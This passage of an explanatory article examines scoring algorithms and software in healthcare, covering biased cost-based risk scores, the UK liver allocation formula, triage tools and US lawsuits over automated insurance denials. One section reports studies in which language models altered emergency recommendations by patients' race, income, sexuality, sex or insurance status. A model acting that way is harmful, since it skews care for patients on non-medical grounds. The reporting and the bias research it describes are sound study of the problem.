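An insurer that refuses care usually sends the patient a written decision that she can appeal. A patient double-booked by software receives what looks like an ordinary appointment. Nobody tells her that she is sharing the slot or what her predicted chance of attending was, so if she has to wait, she will probably assume that the doctor is running late. She also can't know which slot she would have been given with a better score.

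Even if she found out, she would struggle to say what the clinic owed her. Coverage rules entitle patients who meet the conditions to a treatment, but seldom to a 10:00 appointment rather than a 10:30 one. Moving her to a better slot would move somebody else to a worse one. A half-hour wait would also be over long before anyone could hear an appeal.

A booking that delays a cancer scan by a month can harm a patient as much as misreading the scan. Even so, regulators have had less reason to look at booking software than at diagnostic software. Shanklin and colleagues note that American guidelines from 2019 discouraged using data such as race in "critical tasks" like diagnosis, and that scheduling may not count as one.

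A published time limit gives patients grounds to challenge a wait. Since April 2026, GP practices in England have had to see every clinically urgent patient the same day, according to Anima. A patient offered a later appointment can now object that her problem is urgent, if she knows that a person or software classified it as routine. Double-booked patients have no such limit to cite, and they can't tell from a single wait whether it is part of a pattern. The clinic could look for one by comparing its no-show predictions with when patients arrived and when they saw the doctor.

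## Whose value judgements are inside triage and transplant scores?

Most patients who get a bad appointment slot lose half an hour. Scores also help determine who gets a donated liver, extra nursing or the first free bed in an emergency department, and a low ranking for any of these can be fatal. A committee or company that the patient never meets usually decides what such a score should predict.

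### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many American hospitals offer extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and quicker appointments, to patients with complicated illnesses. Places are limited, so hospitals buy software to find the patients who need this help most. One widely used product ranked patients by how much their care was likely to cost. Sick people tend to cost more, and the billing records already exist.

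*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared Black and white patients at a large hospital who had the same score. The Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. This happened because the software based its scores on predicted costs, and hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients, who had worse access to care, than on white patients who were just as ill. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups.

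The hospital automatically put forward the 3% of patients with the highest scores, and 17.7% of them were Black. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients in that group with sicker Black patients from outside it until no such swaps were possible, which raised the Black share to 46.5%.

The 46.5% figure comes from a simulation that used each patient's actual illnesses, which a model can only estimate, and moved places only from white patients to Black ones. People often cite it as the result of predicting illness instead of cost, but the researchers tested that separately by training new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top group when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. This one design decision nearly doubled their share, though the change was smaller than in the simulation.

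Predicting cost can be reasonable. A hospital that wants to prevent expensive admissions has a reason to look for expensive patients, but it shouldn't then tell anyone that the places go to the sickest. Counting illnesses involves a value judgement too, because the sickest patients aren't always the ones a place would help most, as in the earlier example of 100 patients and 20 places.

The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed them in its own national data. Together they tried predicting a mixture of cost and health. Black patients were still sicker than white patients with the same scores, but the gap was 84% smaller. New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software, asking it to stop using the software unless it could show that the product didn't perpetuate racial disparities.

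### How the UK scores patients for a liver

Until 2018, a donated liver in the UK generally went first to the local transplant centre, which gave it to the sickest suitable patient. NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that manages organ donation, describes the replacement in its *National Liver Offering Scheme*. NHSBT now offers most livers donated by adults after brain-stem death to a named patient anywhere in the country. For most patients, the ranking depends on the Transplant Benefit Score, which estimates how much longer the patient would live with that liver than without a transplant. The patient's surgeon can still turn the liver down.

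Written as a formula, the score is

$$B = \int_0^T S_1(t)\,dt - \int_0^T S_0(t)\,dt$$

Here $S_1(t)$ is the patient's chance of being alive at time $t$ with the liver, $S_0(t)$ is the chance without it, and $T$ is five years. Each integral is the number of days the patient can expect to live during those five years. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the software estimates both from 16 facts about the patient, including age, blood tests and kidney function, and six about the donor.

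A working group set up in 2013 chose this target. NHSBT had asked it to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined. Allen, Taylor and colleagues simulated the alternatives in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. One ranked patients only by survival without a transplant, and another only by survival after one. Subtracting the first from the second is a sensible compromise. NHSBT also discussed the scheme's principles with patient groups.

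The five-year limit is harder to defend. NHSBT chose it because longer-term data were lacking when the scheme was set up, according to PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response by seven patient organisations. PSC is primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that often affects young adults. An invented example shows why the limit matters. For simplicity, it assumes that doctors know exactly how long each patient will live.

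| Patient | Survival without a transplant | Survival with a transplant | Years gained | Years gained within the five-year limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 2 years | 30 years | 28 | 3 |
| Aged 62 | 1 year | 12 years | 11 | 4 |

The older patient gets the liver, although the younger patient would gain 17 more years of life than the older one. Someone could defend that result by arguing that the older patient will die sooner without a transplant, or that a year of life matters equally at any age and distant predictions are unreliable. But NHSBT chose the time limit because of the data it had, and that choice also determines how much later years count, which is a moral question.

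### Do younger patients lose out?

The charities quoted a modelling study based on patients whom Edinburgh's transplant unit had assessed since 2002. The researchers compared two age groups with equally severe liver disease, as measured by UKELD, a British severity score based on blood tests. The table gives the median for each group.

| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
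| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The score counts survival only up to five years (1,826 days), so both groups come close to the maximum after a transplant, and any advantage that younger patients have in later decades isn't counted. Almost all of the difference in scores comes from predicted survival without a transplant. Some older patients could score high enough for a likely offer while their disease was still too mild to qualify for the waiting list, whereas many younger patients needed very severe disease to score that high. The American score and the one used by Eurotransplant, which allocates organs across several European countries, did not favour either age group.

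If older people do die much sooner than younger people with the same blood results, the formula is working as its designers intended. But the researchers warned that biases in the waiting-list records might make the predictions inaccurate. For example, if doctors used to rush livers to young patients who were deteriorating, few of those patients would have died waiting, and a model trained on those records could wrongly predict that young patients can safely wait. Extending the five-year limit would not correct that mistake.

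Younger patients already waited longer under the old system, according to the website agediscrimination.info, but the gap has widened since 2018. The Edinburgh researchers also acknowledged that death rates have evened out across age groups and that short-term deaths on the waiting list have fallen.

The scheme's longer record is less impressive. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports the share of adults who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. That share was 10 to 11% before the scheme and has ranged from 6 to 12% in the years since, though the pandemic disrupted some of them. One-year survival after a transplant hasn't changed significantly.

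Neither measure accounts for patients' quality of life while they wait. One patient told the charities of waiting more than three years and becoming too ill to work. Another, who was 27 at the time of the transplant, had secretly planned suicide. The charities want quality of life to count towards who gets a liver. Someone would then have to decide how many days of life a year of constant itching is worth. Doctors have no well-tested way to measure such suffering in these patients, but leaving it out gives it a weight of zero.

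The scheme has a separate list, ranked by waiting time, for some patients who have terrible symptoms but a low risk of dying soon. For each liver that reaches this stage, the software picks one of the two lists at random, with a 10% chance of picking the separate one. NHSBT bases that percentage on the separate list's share of new patients. The scheme therefore already combines maximizing benefit with a lottery and a queue.

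### NHSBT's response

NHSBT has adjusted the formula several times. In October 2022 it updated the estimates behind the score. The new estimates included whether a patient was in hospital, which the statisticians had found to be a significant predictor. NHSBT set that factor to zero in May 2023 after its advisers discussed it, so a committee can evidently override the statistics when it dislikes their effect.

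The draft of a formal review went further. According to PSC Support's *Our Response to the Review*, from September 2025, it recommended no longer using age as an unadjusted variable, measuring need by more than the risk of death, letting people calculate scores for themselves, and introducing appeals. PSC Support welcomed all this but complained that NHSBT had failed for more than five years to make changes it had already agreed to.

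The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 still listed age among the score's inputs. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin*, the review is now complete, and Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford are leading its implementation. Rowe, a critic of the score who worked on the Edinburgh modelling, is now helping to replace it.

If the reform sends more livers to people in their thirties, some people in their sixties will die who would have lived under the present scheme, though the reform may still be fairer.

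### Stanford blames "our algorithm"

In December 2020, Stanford's hospital in California had its first Covid-19 vaccines, but not enough for all its staff. Only seven of its 1,300 residents and fellows, the doctors in training who did much of the work on the wards, were among the first 5,000 people selected. About 100 of them protested, and a manager told them, "Our algorithm…clearly didn't work," as BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) reports.

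The algorithm was a formula that Stanford staff had written. It favoured people at high risk on paper, such as older employees, according to Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line*. The residents said they had also heard that having no assigned "location" put them at a disadvantage, Talking Points Memo reported. Residents move between departments, so a formula based on a single workplace can miss somebody who works in several dangerous ones.

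Giving priority to older staff was reasonable in itself, because Covid-19 was much deadlier for them. But an employee's risk of dying from an infection caught at work is the chance of catching it there multiplied by the chance of then dying from it, so a professor who works from home has no such risk at any age. The University of California's hospital in nearby San Francisco instead gave priority to the employees with the most patient contact, including janitors.

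Stanford could have caught the mistake, because anyone who read the list could see, without any mathematics, that almost all the residents were missing. The residents wrote that, as they understood it, someone had identified the error on the Tuesday, but the hospital decided not to revise the plan before releasing it that week (Michigan Public, 2020). Neither residents nor department heads had any part in designing the plan, a resident told The Stanford Daily (*Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm*).

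In its official statement, printed by Palo Alto Online (2020), Stanford took "complete responsibility" for the errors and promised an immediate revision. That was a better answer than the manager's. An article by STAT, republished by PBS, likewise said that the questions about what went wrong were for the people involved, not the tool.

### Software that helps triage nurses

Emergency department nurses sort patients as they arrive, often into the five levels of the Emergency Severity Index, which range from patients who need immediate treatment to those who can safely wait. Some hospitals now also give nurses a computer's recommendation. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (2025), a study in *NEJM AI* led by Andrew Taylor of Yale, measured what happened at three sites that did this.

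The tool is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees built from past visits. According to Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?*, it uses information available on arrival, such as age and sex, and shows the nurse its recommendation. The medical AI company iatroX summarises the results, which cover 174,648 visits. Triage identified 83.1% of critical-care patients, up from 78.8%, and the median time from arrival to the first care area fell from 12 minutes to 8.

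Of every 1,000 patients who needed critical care, nurses missed about 212 without the tool and 169 with it. Catching those 43 additional patients is a worthwhile gain, but the study compared periods before and after the tool arrived, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed. Taylor has since co-authored an economic evaluation, *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), with several employees of Danaher, the vendor's parent company. A replication by people with no stake in the product would be valuable.

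This tool also depends on a choice of what to predict. It predicts which patients will need admission, surgery or intensive care, so it isn't designed to find someone in agony from a kidney stone who will go home that evening. Admission also depends on doctors' past decisions, and if they sent some groups of patients home too readily, a model trained on those decisions could underestimate how urgently such patients need care, much as the cost model underestimated the needs of Black patients. The published gains don't show whether this happens.

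### What language models do with a social label

Language models can read the full account of a patient's case instead of a few measurements. In an early test, researchers gave a model 10,000 pairs of past emergency visits with different severity levels and had it judge how acute each case was. It did about as well as a physician, according to HealthDay's *Large Language Models May Aid Emergency Department Triage* (2024), and models have improved greatly since then. But such a model has no instructions on which social facts should affect a patient's priority unless the hospital writes them.

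Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested how patients' social backgrounds affect AI models' recommendations in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave each of 1,000 emergency cases 32 different patient backgrounds and left the medical details unchanged, as Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* explains. Nine models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations. Any consistent difference between two versions of a case must come from the patient's background.

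The review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that nine models all changed their advice depending on how the case described the patient. They more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For LGBTQIA+ patients, they recommended mental health assessments at roughly six to seven times the expected rate. They recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes.

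Not all of these changes harm the patient with the label. Marking a homeless man as urgent gets him seen sooner, and a good doctor might do so because he has nowhere to recover. But someone else then waits longer, and a hospital should decide openly whether homelessness should affect priority. A patient's income is not a medical reason for a scan. A needless psychiatric assessment can insult a patient and distract staff from the actual complaint.

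Omar also co-wrote later tests of the same kind, on stomach and bowel complaints in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) and on dizziness in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026). Evidence from other groups is therefore a more useful check. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that their output varied with sex, ethnicity, income and insurance. One of them, Qwen, more often recommended transferring uninsured patients and estimated that women needed less pain medication.

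Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) studied emergency triage in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*. They found that language models performed better than older machine-learning methods when data were missing or came from a different setting, but they also found biases linked to combinations of sex and race. A hospital might reasonably prefer a language model because it handles such data better, and still need to correct its biases.

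All these tests used written cases, and none shows that a patient waited longer in a real department. The effect sizes are also specific to the models tested, and newer models have replaced most of those. A hospital can run the same test on its current model, with its own cases, before using it in patient care.

### Is a formula easier to criticize than a nurse?

Researchers can't give a nurse the same patient 32 times, because she would notice. They can compare how different staff treat similar people, as Wisniewski and Walker did when callers of different races rang doctors' offices, but that measures an average across many offices, not how one person decides. Human triage may well contain the same prejudices as the language models, which learned from human writing, but those prejudices are much harder to measure in people. A nurse who sincerely believes she treats everyone alike can't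 say how much a patient's accent affected her.

Researchers can also test a published formula. The Edinburgh researchers could run patients through the liver score and see how much age mattered. Under the old system, they would have had to work out how doctors at each transplant centre weighed age. NHSBT also discloses mistakes in its regular reports. In September 2019, an untested software change altered how many patients appeared on the lists of named candidates, and NHSBT took eight days to remove it. If a surgeon misjudged a few patients over eight days, probably no report would record it.

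Publishing a list of inputs isn't enough, though. PSC Support and the other charities said the weight given to each factor was unclear, and many patients couldn't follow the calculation even if it were clear. A score can also make a moral choice look technical. Patients would argue with a surgeon who announced that years of life after the fifth didn't count, but few would think to question the same choice when it is written as the upper limit of an integral.

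There is also a case for keeping some private judgement. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped still go to a transplant centre, whose doctors choose the recipient. PSC Support calls this "a lifeline" for some of its members, because doctors can use it to help patients whom the national score disadvantages. Abolishing that discretion before the new score works would hurt them. But a patient whose doctor never uses that discretion in her favour may not find out why.

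Simple published rules are the easiest to challenge. The UK's old heart transplant rules ranked children behind adults for any heart from a donor aged 16 or over, and urgently ill children waited up to five times as long as urgent adults. On 2 December 2026, after criticism from doctors, families and MPs, NHSBT announced that children would often go to the top of the list from the following week, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). NHSBT expects the number of child heart transplants to rise by a third. Some adults will wait longer, and some may die waiting, but they and their families can see the rule and argue against it.

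## What have courts decided about automated cuts to care?

Courts have stopped two American states from using formulas to cut disabled people's home care. Patients suing insurers have so far won only the right to continue their lawsuits, and no court appears to have ruled that an insurer broke the law by using software to deny care.

News reports often don't make that difference clear. An insurer usually asks the judge to dismiss a lawsuit at the start. At that stage, as in the Humana case, the judge assumes the patients' allegations are true and decides only whether the law would give them a remedy. Patients who get past this stage can demand the insurer's documents and question its staff, but they still have to prove their allegations.

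### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas's Medicaid programme pays for attendants who help elderly and disabled people wash, dress and eat at home. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and used her judgement to set the weekly hours. The state then adopted a formula called Resource Utilization Groups. A nurse still asked more than 280 questions, but software used some of the answers to sort the person into one of 23 groups, and the group largely determined the hours.

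Colin Lecher described the results in The Verge in 2018. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had been getting 56 hours of help a week. The formula gave her 32, although her condition had not improved. Lawyers for the recipients also found that the company that supplied the software had mistakenly used a version that ignored problems caused by diabetes, and had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly. The coding error gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few.

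The recipients won on a different ground, a state law requiring agencies to announce new rules properly so that the public can comment. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, they argued that the state had never made clear that a formula would replace the nurses' judgement. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting them in 2017. In May 2018 the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, found the rule invalid and barred the state from using it.

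The judge did not decide how many hours of care anybody needed, so Arkansas could in principle have announced the same formula properly and adopted it again. But if proper notice had let doctors and recipients try the formula on familiar cases, somebody might have noticed what it did to people with cerebral palsy before it cut their hours.

Arkansas switched to another assessment system in 2019, and some people who had qualified for years lost their benefits. Several sued state officials personally. Officials can usually claim qualified immunity, which protects them from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. In *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022), the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit let damages claims over inadequate notice go ahead despite that defence. The judges did not find any official liable, but the ruling gives officials who approve automated cuts a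 personal reason to check that people are properly notified.

### Idaho's budget formula

Idaho gives adults with developmental disabilities a yearly Medicaid budget for services that help them live outside an institution. An assessor scored each person's needs, and a statistical formula based on past spending used the scores to set the budget. Around 2011 many budgets fell, some by 20 or 30%, according to Richard Eppink of the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho, which sued the state. Idaho at first refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret.

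Once the lawyers obtained the formula, they found that the state had built it on poor data. Eppink has said that officials threw out about two-thirds of their records because of data-entry errors and figures that made no sense. They fitted the formula to the remaining records.

This case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, was about due process, the constitutional requirement that a government use fair procedures before taking away something a person is legally entitled to. In 2015 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld an order protecting people's budgets while the case continued, because the state's letters didn't properly explain the cuts. In March 2016 the trial judge, B. Lynn Winmill, ruled that the formula itself was so unreliable that it produced arbitrary budgets. The state later agreed in a settlement to develop a new one.

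Idaho's recipients therefore won more than Arkansas's, because Idaho had to replace its formula, whereas Arkansas could have fixed its legal fault with better publicity. Both victories also protected people who were still receiving care. For someone who needs help getting out of bed, that is worth more than a payment several years later.

Neither argument works easily against a private insurer. Companies don't have to invite public comment before they change their software, and the constitutional right to due process generally applies only to governments.

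### Two barriers for Medicare Advantage patients

Members of Medicare Advantage plans who sue face two legal obstacles, exhaustion and preemption. Exhaustion means they must finish every stage of Medicare's appeals process before going to court. Preemption means that federal law displaces state law, a serious problem for patients because most American contract, insurance and consumer protection law is state law.

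*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in November 2023, tested both. The plaintiffs, who include the estates of deceased patients, allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to cut off payment for nursing care, and that staff who departed from its estimates risked losing their jobs. In a *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota decided which claims could continue.

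None of the plaintiffs had finished the four stages of appeal. A judge can excuse that only if the patient has submitted a claim for benefits. To decide, the judge considers whether the lawsuit is separate from that claim, whether waiting would do irreparable harm, and whether further appeals would be futile.

Tunheim found that the lawsuit wasn't separate from a claim for benefits, because the patients' real complaint was that UnitedHealth had refused to pay. But he excused them from finishing their appeals on the other two grounds. Some patients had allegedly got worse or died after losing coverage, and a later payment can't undo that. Appeals also looked futile if UnitedHealth, as the plaintiffs allege, used the same repeat denials and late payments that Humana's members describe.

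In *Estate of Barrows v. Humana*, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky also excused the patients from the exhaustion requirement. Both decisions depend on the allegations being true. If the evidence shows that repeat denials were rare, the insurers could raise exhaustion again.

Preemption did more damage to claims under state law. Before 2003, Medicare law displaced only state rules that were inconsistent with federal standards for private plans. Congress then removed that condition, so federal standards now override state law on the same subject even when the two agree. The exceptions are state laws on licensing and insurers' solvency.

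### A promise that doctors would decide

Much of the Lokken case now depends on UnitedHealth's statement in its plan documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about members' care.

Suppose a Medicare plan stops paying for a woman's nursing care after three weeks. If she argues that she needed a fourth week, a judge would have to apply Medicare's standard for nursing care, a subject federal law already covers. She could also argue that the company let software make the decision after promising that clinical staff would. For that claim, the judge would only have to compare what the company wrote with what it did.

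Tunheim allowed the second kind of argument and let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith proceed. He dismissed the claims for insurance bad faith and unjust enrichment (keeping money that in fairness belongs to someone else), and those based on Oregon, Minnesota and California statutes, because they would have required him to judge UnitedHealth's coverage decisions or how it made them.

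This is an odd way to protect patients, because a patient could win over a medically correct denial if software made it, but would lose if a reviewing doctor carelessly refused care she was owed. The claim also depends on the insurer's wording, and UnitedHealth could drop the sentence from next year's documents. Medicare's rules on who may deny care would still apply, but patients could no longer enforce this promise.

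Tunheim treated the lawsuit as a dispute about benefits when he considered exhaustion, but treated the surviving claims as ordinary contract disputes when he considered preemption. The legal tests differ, so these positions don't necessarily contradict each other, but an appeals court might not accept both.

The Kentucky judge, Rebecca Grady Jennings, avoided most of this difficulty. She read nearly all the claims against Humana as complaints that members had paid for individual review by medical professionals and received something cheaper. On that reading, most of them didn't need to finish their appeals in the first place. She let the contract and good-faith claims continue, and also claims for fraud and unjust enrichment. (One sentence of her decision lists unjust enrichment among the displaced claims, but her reasoning and final order let it proceed.)

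Humana argued that its coverage document wasn't a contract, but Jennings pointed out that the document describes itself as "part of our contract with you". Humana's better argument was that there was no room for state law because CMS can already punish a plan for misleading its members. Jennings replied that, if the allegations were true, CMS would never review Humana's conduct because no patient would complete the appeals process. But CMS can investigate a plan without waiting for an appeal.

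Both companies deny the central allegation. In the *Rule 26F Report* (2025), Humana called it "categorically false" and said physicians made every decision to deny post-acute care, using Medicare's criteria. UnitedHealth also says its doctors decide. Neither judge has decided who is right.

### What UnitedHealth had to disclose

UnitedHealth wanted to limit the first round of evidence to whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' own cases. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused, and in March 2026 she ordered much broader disclosure (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026).

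| Subject | What UnitedHealth must disclose | What it may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Design | How nH Predict works, its goals and expected benefits, whether the company meant it to supplant doctors, and who developed it | Its source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
| Money | Projected savings on post-acute care, and related records of the naviHealth purchase | The companies' overall value, revenue and profits |
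| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors who make post-acute recommendations | Disciplinary records of naviHealth's other employees |
| Oversight | Its AI Review Board's work on nH Predict, the board's members, and government investigations of AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Facilities | Policies and training for skilled nursing claims since 2017 | The same records for rehabilitation and long-term hospitals |

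The staff records may matter most because they could show whether managers rewarded employees for following the software's estimates. UnitedHealth can show that a physician signed each denial, but the signatures would mean less if managers did this. UnitedHealth must also identify the medical directors and coordinators involved in ending coverage for 300 members of the proposed class. Their testimony could show whether the named plaintiffs' experiences were typical.

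Elkins had a sensible reason for protecting the source code and data, since the remaining claims concern who made the decision, not how well the software predicted recoveries. But the Arkansas lawyers found the diabetes and cerebral palsy errors by examining how a formula worked, and the UnitedHealth plaintiffs may never be able to look for similar mistakes.

Elkins protected the records on rehabilitation and long-term hospitals because the plaintiffs offered nothing to contradict UnitedHealth's sworn evidence that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict there. The records might have helped explain why denials rose at those hospitals too.

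Elkins cited the Senate report to explain why older documents were relevant, writing that it "confirmed" that UnitedHealth's post-acute denial rate more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. She expressly left for later whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions, so her statement is not a court's finding that the software caused the denials, though it could easily be quoted as one.

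Judge Elkins gave UnitedHealth 21 days to hand over the documents. The company missed that deadline, blaming the volume of data and the difficulty of collecting records going back nearly nine years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim*. Elkins then granted its request for a little more time in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting Defendants’ Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026). The documents go to the plaintiffs' lawyers, and the public may not see many of them. Georgetown Law's list of filings in the case includes requests to keep material sealed.

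### How much could the patients recover?

The surviving claims concern a broken promise about process, so the plaintiffs want to measure their loss partly by what that promise was worth. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), they describe a "price premium", the extra amount members paid because they didn't know UnitedHealth used nH Predict.

A hypothetical plan has a million members who each pay $25 a month but would have paid only $24 had they known software would decide their claims. Each member overpaid by $12 a year, so the plan would owe $12 million for every year it broke its promise. That might be enough to change a company's behaviour. But a man who spent $10,000 of his savings on nursing care after a denial would get the same $12 a year as a neighbour who never made a claim. Many Medicare Advantage plans also charge nothing beyond the standard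 Medicare premium, so UnitedHealth could argue that members of those plans didn't overpay.

The plaintiffs are also asking, as an alternative, for compensation for losses caused by the broken promises. That amount could be closer to what a denial cost a patient, but the claim would be harder to separate from the question of what Medicare covered. To show that he lost $10,000 because software made the decision, the man would probably have to show that a doctor would have approved the care. A judge would then be close to deciding a benefits dispute, which the plaintiffs have tried to avoid.

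In May 2026 UnitedHealth told the plaintiffs that it planned to use another defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops customers from suing over a price that the seller filed with a regulator, because a court would then be setting a different price. UnitedHealth can argue that the doctrine applies because Medicare Advantage plans submit bids to CMS. The plaintiffs objected that the company had known about their theory since 2023 and should have raised the defence sooner. They also cited an earlier case in which the doctrine didn't apply because the defendant hadn't told the regulator about the disputed practice.

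Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to add the defence but didn't rule that it would succeed (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). If it succeeds, the patients could lose their simplest way of calculating damages for everyone at once.

### Cigna and the limits of employer-plan law

Most Americans with private insurance get it through an employer, and a federal law called ERISA (the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974) governs most of those plans. ERISA lets members sue for benefits their plan owes them. It also treats whoever decides their claims as a fiduciary, someone who must follow the plan and act solely in the members' interest.

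ERISA limits what a patient injured by a denial can recover. Ruby Calad's doctor wanted her to stay in hospital longer after surgery, but a Cigna discharge nurse decided that she didn't meet the plan's criteria. She went home, developed complications and had to return to hospital. In *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that ERISA displaced her claim for damages under Texas law. A plan member in her position can usually recover the cost of the refused care, but not compensation for the injury.

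Cigna's PxDx system checks bills after treatment, so physical injury is less of an issue. In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, filed in California in 2023, members allege that Cigna's doctors signed off on the refusals without properly reviewing them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. Cigna says that figure is inaccurate.

The two sides summarised the judge's March 2025 ruling in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). He dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits, by Cigna's account because the members couldn't point to anything in their plans that required coverage of the disputed services or prohibited a system like PxDx. He also dismissed half of the original plaintiffs for lack of standing, because they hadn't shown an injury they could sue over. The case is still named after Suzanne Kisting-Leung, but her claims didn't survive.

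The court let three plaintiffs pursue a claim that Cigna breached its fiduciary duty, and let two of them also pursue a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law. The state claim relies on a California statute that requires licensed physicians to decide whether care is medically necessary. Neither claim can lead to large damages. The fiduciary claim seeks equitable relief, which can include orders to handle insurance claims differently, and the California law allows court orders and the return of money, but not compensation for every loss.

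In the UnitedHealth case, Tunheim had dismissed a claim under the same California competition law because Medicare law displaced it. The judge in Cigna's case let one go ahead for members of employer plans. So a 64-year-old Californian with insurance from work may be able to use the state law against her insurer, but she can't use it against a Medicare Advantage plan a year later.

Cigna says that before approving a denial, a medical director considers the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim". That description doesn't mention the patient's medical records. So the two sides may disagree more about whether this review counts as a medical decision than about what the doctors do.

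A second lawsuit, *Snyder v. Cigna*, began in Connecticut in November 2023. The plaintiffs make similar allegations about PxDx and also rely on ERISA and state unfair-competition law. The parties started exchanging evidence in March 2024, more than a year before the parties in California, and the two groups of plaintiffs now share witnesses. Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages in the California case, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The last scheduled testimony from a Cigna representative, for use in both cases, was due in mid-October 2026.

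### The cases in late 2026

All four lawsuits are proposed class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. To certify a class, a judge must find that the members' claims have enough in common to decide together. Without certification, few patients would spend years in court over a small overpayment or a $350 blood test.

Insurers have good arguments against class certification. Humana says the proposed class in its case probably includes millions of people. Cigna argues that each service has its own coverage policy, that some members appealed and others didn't, and that patients who stayed in its network usually owed nothing.

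In March 2026, a judge in the same Minnesota federal court that is hearing Lokken refused to certify a class of patients suing UMR, a UnitedHealth company, over coverage of HIV prevention. The patients' expert had tried to identify class members by inferring from billing data why doctors had ordered certain tests, and the judge found the method not rigorous enough (Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit Defeats Class Bid Over HIV Prevention Coverage* (2026)).

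That problem is easier to avoid if the class is everyone who bought a plan, because the insurer knows who they are. If the class is people whose denials resulted from nH Predict, somebody would have to work out whether the estimate affected each decision. The plaintiffs therefore have a practical reason to define their loss as an overpayment, even though that leaves out most of what a denied patient went through.

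The table shows where the three cases with recent schedules stand. The Lokken dates come from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), and the Barrows dates from the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026). In August, the parties in the Cigna case proposed the October date.

| Case | Claims still alive | Deadline to request class certification | Trial |
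|---|---|---|---|
| Lokken v. UnitedHealth | Contract, good faith | 31 December 2026, though later orders may have moved it | About 6 December 2027, with the same caution |
| Barrows v. Humana | Contract, good faith, unjust enrichment, fraud | 15 October 2026 | No date until after the class ruling |
| Kisting-Leung v. Cigna | Breach of fiduciary duty, California unfair competition | 29 October 2026 | 30 November 2027 |

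As of 18 September, the Lokken docket listed no request for certification and no ruling on the merits. The October deadlines in the other two cases have passed. Even if those plaintiffs filed on time, the insurers' responses aren't due until January 2027 and the plaintiffs' replies until March or April, so rulings are unlikely before the spring. A settlement could end any of these cases before a court decides whether the insurer did what the patients allege.

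Some of the patients in the Lokken case have died without seeing it resolved. When the plaintiffs amended their complaint in April 2024, three patients had already died and their estates were suing for them. William Hull was then suing on his own behalf, but he has since died. In July 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyers filed *Plaintiffs’ Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties* (2026), asking the court to let his executors take his place.

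## Does a human reviewer make the decision a human one?

Cigna, Humana and UnitedHealth all tell the courts that their doctors, not their software, make the denials. CMS requires a clinician to review every denial in the WISeR pilot, and several American laws require something similar of insurers. A doctor's signature on a denial proves that the doctor took part, but not that the doctor had the time, information or freedom to decide differently.

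### One hundred hours for 300,000 claims

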